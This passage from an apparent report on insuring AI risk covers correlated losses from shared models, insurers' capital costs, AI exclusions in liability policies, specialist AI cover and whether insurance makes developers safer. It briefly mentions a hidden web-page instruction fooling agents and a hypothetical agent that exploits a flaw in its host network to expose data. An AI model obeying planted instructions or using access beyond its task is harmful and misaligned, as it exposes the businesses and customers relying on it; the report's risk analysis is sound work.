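The example with one shared model is only a slight exaggeration. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80 percent of business deployments of frontier AI. If the 10,000 firms were split evenly among three models with independent faults, the standard deviation would fall from $315 million to $182 million. With ten such models, it would be about $100 million, still ten times what it would be if the firms' losses were independent.

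Faults in different models may also be related, since developers use similar training methods. The same hidden instruction in a web page might fool several companies' agents. Leung and colleagues recommend keeping a second model ready, which can protect a business against an outage but won't help if the first model has been giving slightly wrong answers unnoticed for months.

Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but an insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast. AI failures aren't confined by place and time in this way, according to a white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. An insurer could instead limit how many customers it covers who rely on the same model, but it would first have to know which model each customer uses. Most customers' policies don't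 mention AI.

A single AI failure can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. RAND identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, sorts possible events into six families and lists professional, cyber, general liability and directors' policies among those affected. If a coding agent's mistake shuts down a payment company, customers may claim for their losses, the company may claim for its own lost income, and shareholders may sue its directors. Three departments of the same insurer could have treated these as separate risks.

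*The coverage gap*, an article about AI exclusions, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as telling the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. But he says they can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. In the example with 10,000 firms, a year with such a fault costs about nine times as much as the $500 million loss, although no firm loses more than $1 million.

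Some evidence suggests that insurers can bear shared failures more easily than this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from about $400 million to $1.5 billion, and the cyber insurance market changed little. Leung and colleagues accept that it would count against their view of shared models if insurers coped this well with the failure of a major AI provider. But CrowdStrike's fault was obvious within minutes, and the company withdrew the update in under two hours. A model that gave bad advice without anyone noticing would have more time to do damage.

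### Why capital can set the price

An insurer must be able to pay as soon as a disaster happens, so it needs capital, which is money its investors could lose. For taking that risk, they expect to earn more than safe bonds pay. Suppose an insurer sets aside $20 billion to back a developer's policy with a $20 billion limit, and its investors want 8 percent a year more than bonds pay. The capital then costs $1.6 billion a year. If the chance of having to pay the full limit is 0.1 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $20 million. Before expenses, the insurer has to charge $1.62 billion a year, about 80 times the expected loss.

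Knowing the odds better would barely change this price. If a disaster were ten times more likely, the insurer would have to charge $1.8 billion, or 11 percent more. If the developer halved the chance of a disaster, its premium would fall by $10 million. The insurer's main problem with a policy like this is finding $20 billion that it doesn't need for anything else.

The example's price of 8.1 percent is consistent with the few prices available. From conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a few of them might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for about 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. He expects hardly anyone to offer cover much above $500 million at any price. The match between the example and these quotes doesn't prove that capital explains them, because an insurer that held less capital but feared a 5 percent chance of disaster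 could charge the same amount.

The largest developers could afford a premium of $1.62 billion, which is about 2.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover. But the Geneva Association thinks high premiums could deter many smaller businesses.

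A rich developer might see no point in buying insurance. Anthropic, for example, has more than $130 billion and could set aside $20 billion to cover losses itself. Insurance is worth buying only if the insurer can provide the money more cheaply than the developer can, which it usually does by using the same capital to back policies against many unrelated risks.

Suppose the insurer sells 20 policies, each with a $20 billion limit, against unrelated catastrophes such as a Japanese earthquake and a Florida hurricane. If each catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the chance that two or more happen in the same year is about 1 in 5,300. If the insurer accepts that chance of being unable to pay in full, $20 billion of capital can back all 20 policies. Each customer's share of the capital cost is then $80 million, and the price of each policy falls to $100 million.

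| The insurer's other 19 policies | Capital it needs for all 20 | Yearly price of each policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover unrelated catastrophes | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Pay out in the same disaster | $400 billion | $1.62 billion |

If all 20 policies pay out in the same disaster, diversification gives no discount, and each policy costs as much as it would alone. The capital would also be very hard to find, because the world's reinsurers together had a little over $700 billion in 2025, and most of it already backed other risks. An AI catastrophe might also reduce the value of that capital. An insurer holding technology companies' shares and bonds could lose money on them in the same week that the claims arrived.

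Correlation raises the price of small policies in the same way. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer needs only about $26 million beyond its average claims to survive all but the worst year in 200, and it can charge each firm about $10,200 before expenses. If the firms share the model that fails one year in 200, the insurer needs about $4.4 billion extra and has to charge each firm about $45,200. Few firms would pay that to avoid an average loss of $10,000, and those that did would mostly be firms that expected higher losses than average.

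Insurers can avoid this by excluding the shared failure from the policy and covering the remaining losses, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. They think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry pools its incident data, agrees on standards and builds models of AI catastrophes. Although several of the contributors work for companies that would sell these policies, Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst cases, such as biological weapons or a loss of control over AI systems.

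### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

Trout reviews how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, all of which were once new to them. He concludes that they handle recognised risks competently, even when unsure of the odds, but fail ruinously with risks they never thought of. If he is right, failing to foresee a risk is a bigger problem for insurers than lacking data on it.

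Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, since hackers also change their methods and can strike many companies through the same software. Trout judges insurers by their loss ratio, the claims they pay divided by the premiums they earn. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent, and a ratio above 90 percent suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims. When ransomware spread, the ratio for US cyber insurance rose from about 45 percent in 2019 to nearly 70 percent in 2020. Insurers raised their prices sharply and required better security, and the ratio returned to the normal range within two years.

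Those results come from years of frequent, fairly small attacks. For a cyber catastrophe, insurers still depend on estimates, and the ones Trout collected vary considerably.

| Year of estimate | What it measures | Where | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Insured losses | Worldwide | £20 billion |
| 2018 | Economic losses in the worst year in 100 | Financial firms worldwide | $270–350 billion |
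| 2019 | Insured losses in chosen scenarios | United States | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | Insured losses in chosen scenarios | United Kingdom | £29 billion |
| 2023 | Insured losses in the worst year in 250 | United States | $30 billion |
| 2023 | Economic losses over five years in chosen scenarios | United States | $1,100 billion |

Much of the variation comes from estimates measuring different things, and the two figures for insured losses in the United States are close. Trout thinks comparable estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten, but for an insurer deciding how much capital to hold, that is the difference between $20 billion and $200 billion. No cyberattack has yet been large enough to show which estimates are right.

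American insurers recognised the danger of nuclear power and covered it before it had caused a single claim. In 1957 they pooled their money to offer $60 million of liability cover per reactor, a record at the time. They set aside part of each premium and later refunded what claims had not used up, so that a wrong guess about the odds would cost their customers less. The pools survived the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which cost them about $70 million. But the cover offered in 1957 was less than 1 percent of the $7 billion in property damage that a government study that year estimated the worst accident could cause.

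Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism cover in commercial property policies without charging for it. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned a large reinsurer, admitted to shareholders that the company had overlooked or dismissed the possibility of large-scale terrorism losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* puts the insured losses from the 11 September attacks at more than $40 billion. Insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the cost.

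The same article compares this with a scenario from Trout and colleagues in which an AI disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage. If insurers then withdrew cover, businesses might stop using AI or put off investments, and the wider economic loss could reach several trillion dollars. The scenario is not a forecast, but insurers did withdraw cover in 2001 for a risk they had been insuring without charge.

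Pandemics don't fit either pattern neatly. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, many American insurers excluded viruses from policies that replace a business's lost income, which spared them most claims over Covid-19. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis tournament had paid for pandemic cover every year, and collected more than £100 million when they cancelled the 2020 event. But many British insurers had sold small businesses cover for disease outbreaks, with local ones in mind. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that much of this cover applied to the national lockdown.

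British insurers knew about pandemics before Covid-19, but they had not imagined that a government would close most of the country's shops and restaurants at once. American insurers also knew about terrorism before the September 11 attacks, since a bomb at the World Trade Center had cost them about $500 million in 1993. It is therefore easier to distinguish recognised risks from unimagined ones after a disaster than before it, and insurers tend to miss how many policies one event can trigger.

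By Trout's standard, AI catastrophes are at least partly recognised. Developers, researchers and insurers have published scenarios, and Anthropic described several in its S-1. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the company's admission that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Trout argues that even an insurer that can't judge the technology can set a rough price from facts it can easily check, such as how widely a developer's products are used and in which industries. A developer that released its models more widely would then at least pay more, but insurers still wouldn't be willing to cover the whole loss. Nuclear insurers in 1957 limited their cover to $60 million because they understood the danger.

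## What AI insurance covers, excludes and leaves to the companies

In late 2026, insurers advertised limits of up to about $50 million for policies that explicitly cover AI. American insurers offered more than that for each nuclear reactor in 1957, even before adjusting for inflation. Most insured AI losses would fall under ordinary business policies, which insurers wrote without AI in mind and are now starting to narrow. Companies pay for losses their insurance doesn't cover, which for a frontier developer means almost everything above a few hundred million dollars.

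### What ordinary policies would pay

A business usually holds several policies, and the kind of harm determines which one applies. The table draws on a National Law Review guide to AI and insurance, the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026), and Leung and colleagues.

| Policy | An AI claim it might pay | What the insurer might dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | The baker's injuries and wrecked shop | Whether the model's malfunction was an accident of the kind covered |
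| Professional or technology errors (E&O) | A client's losses after an AI coding agent breaks its payment system | Whether relying on AI output counts as a professional service |
| Cyber | The cost of a leak after an agent exposes customers' records | Whether anyone gained unauthorised access |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | A shareholder suit saying that managers exaggerated what their AI could do | Whether they did so on purpose |
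| Employment practices | A suit by applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejected | Whether the policy covers a decision that no person made |
| Crime | Money that staff sent to a criminal posing as their boss on video | Whether a fake video counts as a direct communication |

The heating company in the earlier example would rely on its general liability policy to pay the baker. That kind of policy covers most accidental injuries and damage to outsiders unless a clause excludes them. An insurer can therefore owe money for an AI accident even if the policy never mentions AI, which insurers call silent cover.

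The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers cover is silent, according to Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* gives the same figure, which comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) report by Trout and colleagues. AIUC is a start-up that insures AI agents. Brokers helped write the report, so the two estimates may not be independent, and both Aon and AIUC earn money when businesses buy AI cover. Insurance Business says the report found the silent exposure mainly in cyber, directors and officers, general liability, and technology errors and omissions policies.

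The AIUC report calls this risk "largely unpriced". Suppose two heating companies each pay $20,000 a year for general liability cover, and one puts an AI controller in 2,000 buildings. If the insurer doesn't ask about AI on its application form, both go on paying $20,000.

Leung and colleagues got a very different result when they compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where an insurer took any visible position on whether a product covered a threat, it claimed to cover the threat in 53 percent of cases, was silent in 28 percent and excluded it in 20 percent. This method gives a start-up's new policy the same weight as the general liability policy that nearly every business holds. It also takes insurers' advertising at face value, so the researchers treat the 53 percent as an upper bound. The 90 percent figure is probably closer to what businesses actually have.

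Cyber policies are harder to apply to AI because they define the events they cover, usually with a human hacker in mind. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a hypothetical company that gives an AI agent access to its network to find and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. Because the company let the agent into its network, the insurer may say that no unauthorised access took place. A company broken into by someone else's agent, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, should find it easier to show that the access was unauthorised. Carrier Management reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies.

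A company may need two policies to cover one event. In 2024, staff at the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. The cyber insurer Coalition now sells an add-on that pays for responding to a deepfake. Whether insurance replaces the stolen money would still depend on the wording of the company's crime policy.

A fault that affects many customers can quickly use up a policy's limit. E&O and D&O policies normally apply to claims made during the policy year, and some exclude errors from before a set date. The lawyer David Halbreich explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that insurers also treat claims from the same or related errors as a single claim. Suppose a software company's model slowly gets worse over 18 months, and 100 customers each lose $200,000. If the insurer treats these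 as one claim under a policy with a $5 million limit, it pays $5 million of the $20 million. If the first customer complained in an earlier year, the current policy may not cover the later claims.

### Clauses that remove AI

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Insurers could use them from January 2026. The three main versions would treat the baker's claim differently.

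| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI | Would the heating company's insurer pay the baker? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | Probably not |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | Yes |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate cover for products sold and jobs finished | Not under that cover |

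Under CG 40 47, the insurer has to show three things to refuse the claim. It can easily show one of them, that there was bodily injury or property damage, because the claim involves burns and wrecked ovens.

The insurer also has to show that the controller used generative AI. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition depends on what the model can do, and a frontier model can write text and code, even if the heating company objects that its controller only sorted alarms into real and false ones. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a simpler program trained only to read pressure sensors.

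Finally, the harm must "arise out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase broadly, so AI need not be the main cause. The insurer could still refuse the claim if the landlord had also skipped an inspection. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives a similar example: if a builder uses AI for only one estimate on a job, a later claim connected with that estimate could be excluded. Courts usually make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, and interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour, so the heating company would have a chance of winning. No court had issued a leading decision on these forms by July 2026.

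The exclusion can cost the developer money too. Suppose the heating company has a $2 million policy and no other assets, and the jury puts 30 percent of the blame for the baker's $8 million loss on the developer. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the developer pays $2.4 million whether or not the insurer pays, and the exclusion cuts what the baker receives from $4.4 million to $2.4 million. In states where she can collect everything from either defendant, she receives the full $8 million, but the exclusion raises the developer's bill from $6 million to $8 million. A contract that lets the developer reclaim the money from the heating company won't help, since the heating company has nothing left.

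W.R. Berkley, another American insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover the people who manage employee benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. The exclusion bars any claim arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". If the heating company's shareholders sued its directors for installing the controller, the directors would have no cover. They might have none even if the company had never used AI, because the exclusion also applies when staff fail to spot someone else's AI-generated content, such as a forged invoice.

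Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which arguably includes a spam filter. National Law Review points out that brokers, risk managers, claim handlers and judges will have to apply this definition, and that few of them know how AI systems work internally. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but extends it to claims "in any way involving" the technology, according to Policyholder Pulse.

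Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 threats as excluded by Berkley's wording and only three by Verisk's. The Verisk count is low because they included only threats that the published wording directly describes. A court that read "arising out of" broadly could find many more excluded.

Insurers can also refuse AI claims under much older clauses. Bloomberg Law advises businesses to worry more about these than about AI exclusions, which few policies contain yet. For example, a general liability policy may exclude data breaches or professional services, so the insurer could refuse a claim over files an AI agent leaked or bad advice it gave.

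### Filing an exclusion and using it

Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, searched the policy forms that insurers in the admitted (state-licensed) market file with regulators. Up to 31 July 2026, it found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, covering the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

Rosanes reports that the 2,369 figure covers umbrella policies, packages for small businesses and E&O as well as general liability, although Bloomberg Law describes it as the number of exclusions filed for general liability. The records are state-level, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states appears at least 40 times. The count also leaves out policies sold outside the admitted market, so it probably understates how widespread exclusions are.

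When a form is in force, the insurer may attach it to a policy. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to *The coverage gap*. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Chubb also has the option to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

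The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says the exclusion CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on general liability policies. Adoption has been much slower than George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo predicted in 2025, when he said 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere.

Insurers have reasons to add AI exclusions slowly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management, says a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. She still expects most types of policy to have some form of AI exclusion soon. According to a Gallagher study that used data from Testudo, AI lawsuits rose by 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, which gives insurers a motive to exclude AI.

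Lawsuits are not the same as insurance claims, however. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in October. Many of the lawsuits concern copyright, patents and privacy, so they may provide little evidence about the injuries and property damage that CG 40 47 excludes.

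Marsh has objected to broad exclusions more strongly than any other large broker. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would recommend that clients avoid any insurer that did so. He argues that AI is usually a new version of an old risk. When a company uses AI in almost every process, nobody can separate the AI from the other causes of an accident, so every claim becomes a dispute about the software's role.

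Lam replies that, without an exclusion, an insurer may refuse to insure the customer at all. That could happen to a company whose main business is AI, but insurers seem unlikely to turn away every builder who has used a chatbot. Marsh's position is unsurprising, since it works for the customers who would lose cover. But it also has the better argument for everyday uses, because a badly written conventional program would have made the boiler just as dangerous.

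Marsh's argument is weaker when thousands of policyholders share a model, because one fault could cause losses at many of them at once, whereas a badly written program in one company's boilers doesn't cause losses at other companies. An insurer could exclude only that kind of event, as Chubb reportedly does. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. Under such a clause, the baker would be covered if a single boiler burst but not if ten thousand did, and the heating company wouldn't know which had happened until it learned whether others were affected.

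Insurers dealt with cyberattacks in a similar order. Businesses first claimed for them under policies that didn't mention hacking. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's of London insurance market required many policies to specify whether they covered such losses. Companies that lost cover could then buy a separate cyber policy. Trades Coverage found no equivalent policy in the admitted market for contractors who lose their AI cover.

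Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* explains why insurers can't solve the problem with one standard clause. Courts may often blame the business that used a model rather than the company that developed it. Which policy pays then depends on whether the business used the model for hiring, professional advice or serving customers.

### Policies that name AI

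Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly names AI losses. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. The products differ in what triggers a payout. The last column shows how many of Leung and colleagues' 55 threats each seller claims in its public materials to cover.

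| Seller and product | What triggers payment | Threats claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC, liability cover | An AI agent fails and causes a loss | 44 |
| Coalition, AI addition to cyber cover | A cyber event that involves AI | 41 |
| Armilla, liability cover | An AI model's error leads to a claim | 30 |
| Testudo, liability cover | Somebody claims for harm from a generative AI system's output | 22 |
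| Apollo, liability cover | An autonomous system causes harm | 16 |
| Munich Re, aiSure | A model performs worse than its seller promised | 12 |

Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold aiSure, which covers companies that break promises to customers about how well their AI will perform. Suppose a software company promises a bank that its model will catch at least 90 percent of fraudulent payments, and agrees to pay $2 million if it doesn't. If the model catches only 84 percent, Munich Re covers the $2 million the company owes. Because the parties agreed in advance on what counts as failure, nobody has to prove carelessness, and the risk is fairly easy to price. This cover doesn't help the baker, who has no such promise. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models is $50 million.

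Armilla, a specialist that sells policies on behalf of larger insurers, began offering liability cover in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. It also offers a product warranty, which AI vendors use to reassure buyers.

AIUC tests a system before insuring it. The company wrote a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, and has independent auditors try to make an agent invent facts, leak data or behave dangerously (Fortune, 2025). The insurance covers both the vendor and its customers for up to $50 million if the agent fails. Rune Kvist, a co-founder who used to work at Anthropic, compares the audits with the crash tests that car insurers helped to develop.

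Testudo, which began selling cover in January 2026, promised brokers that it would not require "invasive, time-consuming audits". Its policy covers injury, property damage, financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement and accidental disclosure of data, which includes everything the baker has suffered. The heating company might not have been able to buy the policy. When Testudo announced its plans, it said it wanted customers that simply use another company's system, and would not yet insure AI developers or vendors that modify a general model to build a particular application.

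Testudo turned developers away on the grounds that their technology E&O policies already covered them. But Leung and colleagues note that these policies often exclude or underinsure AI that a company has built itself. A specialist insurer could therefore turn a smaller developer away because of an E&O policy that doesn't cover the developer's main product.

Larger insurers mostly add AI cover to policies they already sell. AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policies in October 2024, and Google Cloud offers its customers AI cover through a programme with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re. The Geneva Association says such extensions usually come with sublimits or conditions. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that a business may believe it has renewed last year's insurance when the insurer has moved AI losses under a lower limit.

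Even a policy that names AI can leave large gaps. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model that the business uses for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. If the heating company lists one version of a model in January and the developer replaces it in March, an accident in April might fall outside the policy. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. No developer can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers, so an insurer that enforced this exclusion literally could refuse most claims involving frontier models.

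Customers can also lose cover through a mistake on the application form. Insurers now ask for bias tests, records of human oversight and evaluation results, and Halbreich warns that they may treat a wrong answer as a broken promise and refuse to pay. The risk manager who signs the form may not know every model the company's product teams use. Halbreich advises businesses to negotiate wording that lets insurers refuse to pay only if a misstatement was serious and the business knew it was false.

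Leung and colleagues found no product that pays for the losses that accumulate across many policyholders when a shared model fails. One customer might still collect under its own policy, if its insurer could still pay. They also found no product that claims to cover employees' use of AI tools without permission, which is probably a common way for company data to leak.

### What developers keep

Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that frontier developers have the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber cover. OpenAI also bought insurance for newer AI risks through Aon. According to a Reuters summary by Dey, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that this cover was worth up to $300 million, though another person said the amount was significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe.

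More than a year later, Lewin-Smith said that the billions of dollars of cover the largest developers wanted did not exist "on planet Earth". He has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage, but Aon's Kevin Kalinich had already told the Financial Times that insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that build models. Insurers are much keener to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls the insurance industry's "biggest ever opportunity", because a fire at one is a familiar kind of loss and does not spread to others.

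Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its S-1. National Law Review quotes the company as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also says it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Investors could therefore bear the loss from such an incident themselves. Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much cover Anthropic has tried to buy.

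Developers still have a reason to buy a policy that is far too small. Hindustan Times, which carried the Wall Street Journal's article, says insurers sell specialist policies to large AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, who can see that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A $50 million policy would make no practical difference to a company with more than $100 billion, so the company may buy it mainly for that reassurance.

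OpenAI has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Suppose OpenAI put $3 billion into a captive and then caused an accident that cost $5 billion. The captive would pay $3 billion and OpenAI would pay the other $2 billion, but OpenAI's shareholders would bear the full $5 billion loss because the captive's money was also theirs. If an outside insurer had provided the $3 billion of coverage, it would have borne that part of the loss.

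A captive can do more for victims than for shareholders. It keeps money for accidents separate from money for chips, and it can buy reinsurance, which does transfer some of the risk. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims and computing suppliers were each owed $200 billion and shared $100 billion, so the victims received $50 billion. If the developer had put $20 billion of that $100 billion into a captive that paid only victims, they would receive the $20 billion first and then share the remaining $80 billion with the suppliers, bringing the victims' total to about $58 billion. This assumes that the bankruptcy court left the captive's money alone.

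A company can also pay claims from its own funds without setting up a captive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that in 2025 OpenAI considered drawing on roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, and that Anthropic was using its own money towards its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This is the cheapest arrangement in a year without accidents, since the company pays no premium and can use the money for something else. But if an accident happens later, the company may have already spent the money it needs to compensate victims.

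Developers have also taken on some of their customers' risk. Google promised in 2023 to protect its cloud customers against intellectual property claims over generative AI, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar promise. If authors sued 2,000 of a developer's customers for $500,000 each over the same training data, the developer could owe $1 billion, because it would in effect have insured 2,000 businesses against losses with the same cause. Regulators would require an insurer to hold capital for such a promise, but a software company can make it in its terms of service without meeting that requirement.

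For injuries and property damage, contracts more often require the customer to reimburse the developer, as OpenAI's do. That promise is worth most when the customer has insurance to pay for it, so each AI exclusion in a customer's policy leaves OpenAI with more of the risk it thought it had passed on.

### How the limits compare with the losses

OpenAI's reported insurance would have paid at most a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and a $50 million policy would have paid about 3 percent of it. The table compares the main coverage limits with losses that courts, claimants and insurers have quantified.

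| | Amount | Who gives the figure | Does the source sell AI cover? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cover** | | | |
| Armilla's liability limit | $25 million | Insurer's public materials | Yes |
| Munich Re's limit for model errors | $50 million | Munich Re | Yes |
| AIUC's liability limit | $50 million | Insurer's public materials | Yes |
| OpenAI's cover for new AI risks | Up to $300 million | People who spoke to the Financial Times, one of whom said much less | Unknown |
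| **Losses and claims** | | | |
| Wolf River's claim against Google | At least $110 million | Wolf River | No |
| Verdict against Tesla over Autopilot | More than $240 million | Jury | No |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | The parties | No |
| Direct damage in an imagined AI disaster | About $100 billion | AIUC's report | Yes |
| Possible legal liabilities of the largest AI companies | Tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars | Insurers that specialise in AI | Yes |

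The two largest figures come from companies that would benefit if developers bought more insurance. The specialist insurers whose figure is in the last row gave the Wall Street Journal no public calculation to check. Cover would still fall short without these figures, because even a settlement over copied books, which involved no injuries or broken machines, was far above every limit in the table.

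## Whether insurance makes insured companies safer

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. In 1896 American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model safety codes, and CSIS reports that state and local governments nearly always turn such codes into law. But insurance also makes customers less careful, an effect called moral hazard.

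In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers could make AI companies safer if governments help. He works for AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, although he completed the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think insurers will mostly help AI companies limit their legal bills.

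### How an insurer could change a developer's conduct

Suppose a developer wants insurance for an AI agent that pays bills for businesses. The insurer could influence the developer in several ways, but each has a weakness.

| What the insurer does | Why the developer might become more careful | Why it might not work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charges less for a safer agent | Testing lowers the premium | The insurer can't tell which agent is safer |
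| Requires a safeguard, such as human approval of payments above $10,000 | It can't get cover otherwise | Another insurer doesn't ask for it |
| Inspects the agent | Inspectors find faults the developer missed or hid | The developer changes the model the next month |
| Sets a deductible | It pays the first part of every loss | The deductible is tiny compared with its revenue |
| Refuses to insure | It loses customers who demand proof of insurance | It can do without cover |
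| Pays for safety research | It can use the results | Competing insurers' customers can too, so the insurer spends little |

An insurer's refusal to cover a company has the most effect when the company can't operate without insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. According to CSIS, Iran's exports plummeted because nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance. US law, however, doesn't require a frontier developer to have insurance before it releases a model.

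The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* gives a reason to prefer insurers to government regulators, whose pay doesn't depend on results. Car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the US road safety agency did. But an insurer may not keep the benefit of what it spends on prevention. Suppose it spends $50,000 helping a software company fix an agent, and the fix cuts expected claims by $30,000 a year. If a competitor wins the customer after one year by charging less, the first insurer has lost $20,000. According to Trout, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz see this as one reason competing insurers do too little prevention.

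### Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones

Under Trout's test, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts increase the insured company's care by more than the cover reduces it. The boiler example from the start of the report shows when this can happen. An accident would cost $8 million, and $200,000 of testing would cut its chance from 10 percent to 4 percent. The table gives the expected harm for two developers, first without insurance and then with full cover.

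| Developer | No insurance | Insurer checks the testing | Insurer doesn't check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can pay the full $8 million | $320,000 | $320,000 | $800,000 |
| Can pay only $2 million | $800,000 | $320,000 | $800,000 |

Insurance removes the richer developer's incentive to test, and a careful insurer only restores it. Abraham and Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of what insurers do similarly limits a problem that insurance created.

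The poorer developer wouldn't test without insurance, so a careful insurer makes it safer. But like other judgment-proof companies, it wouldn't choose to buy insurance, because going uninsured costs it $200,000 on average, while testing and the premium together cost $520,000. So insurance can help most with companies that won't buy it unless a customer or the law requires it. It can also help a rich developer that underestimates the danger, but that developer won't buy it voluntarily either, because it will think the premium is too high.

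Studies of other industries, which Trout reviews, give mixed results.

| Risk | What researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Driving, as more people became insured | Strong evidence of moral hazard |
| Driving, when insurers monitored volunteers | Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and then became 30 percent safer |
| Frequent, minor pollution | Insurance sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it slightly |
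| Rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks | Insurance seemed to reduce harm |
| Lawsuits by employees | Insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued |

Trout concludes that insurance works better for catastrophes than for small accidents. One experiment he cites supports this. People took less care after they bought insurance, but the drop was smaller when the accident was very unlikely. This may be because they were already ignoring the danger before they bought insurance.

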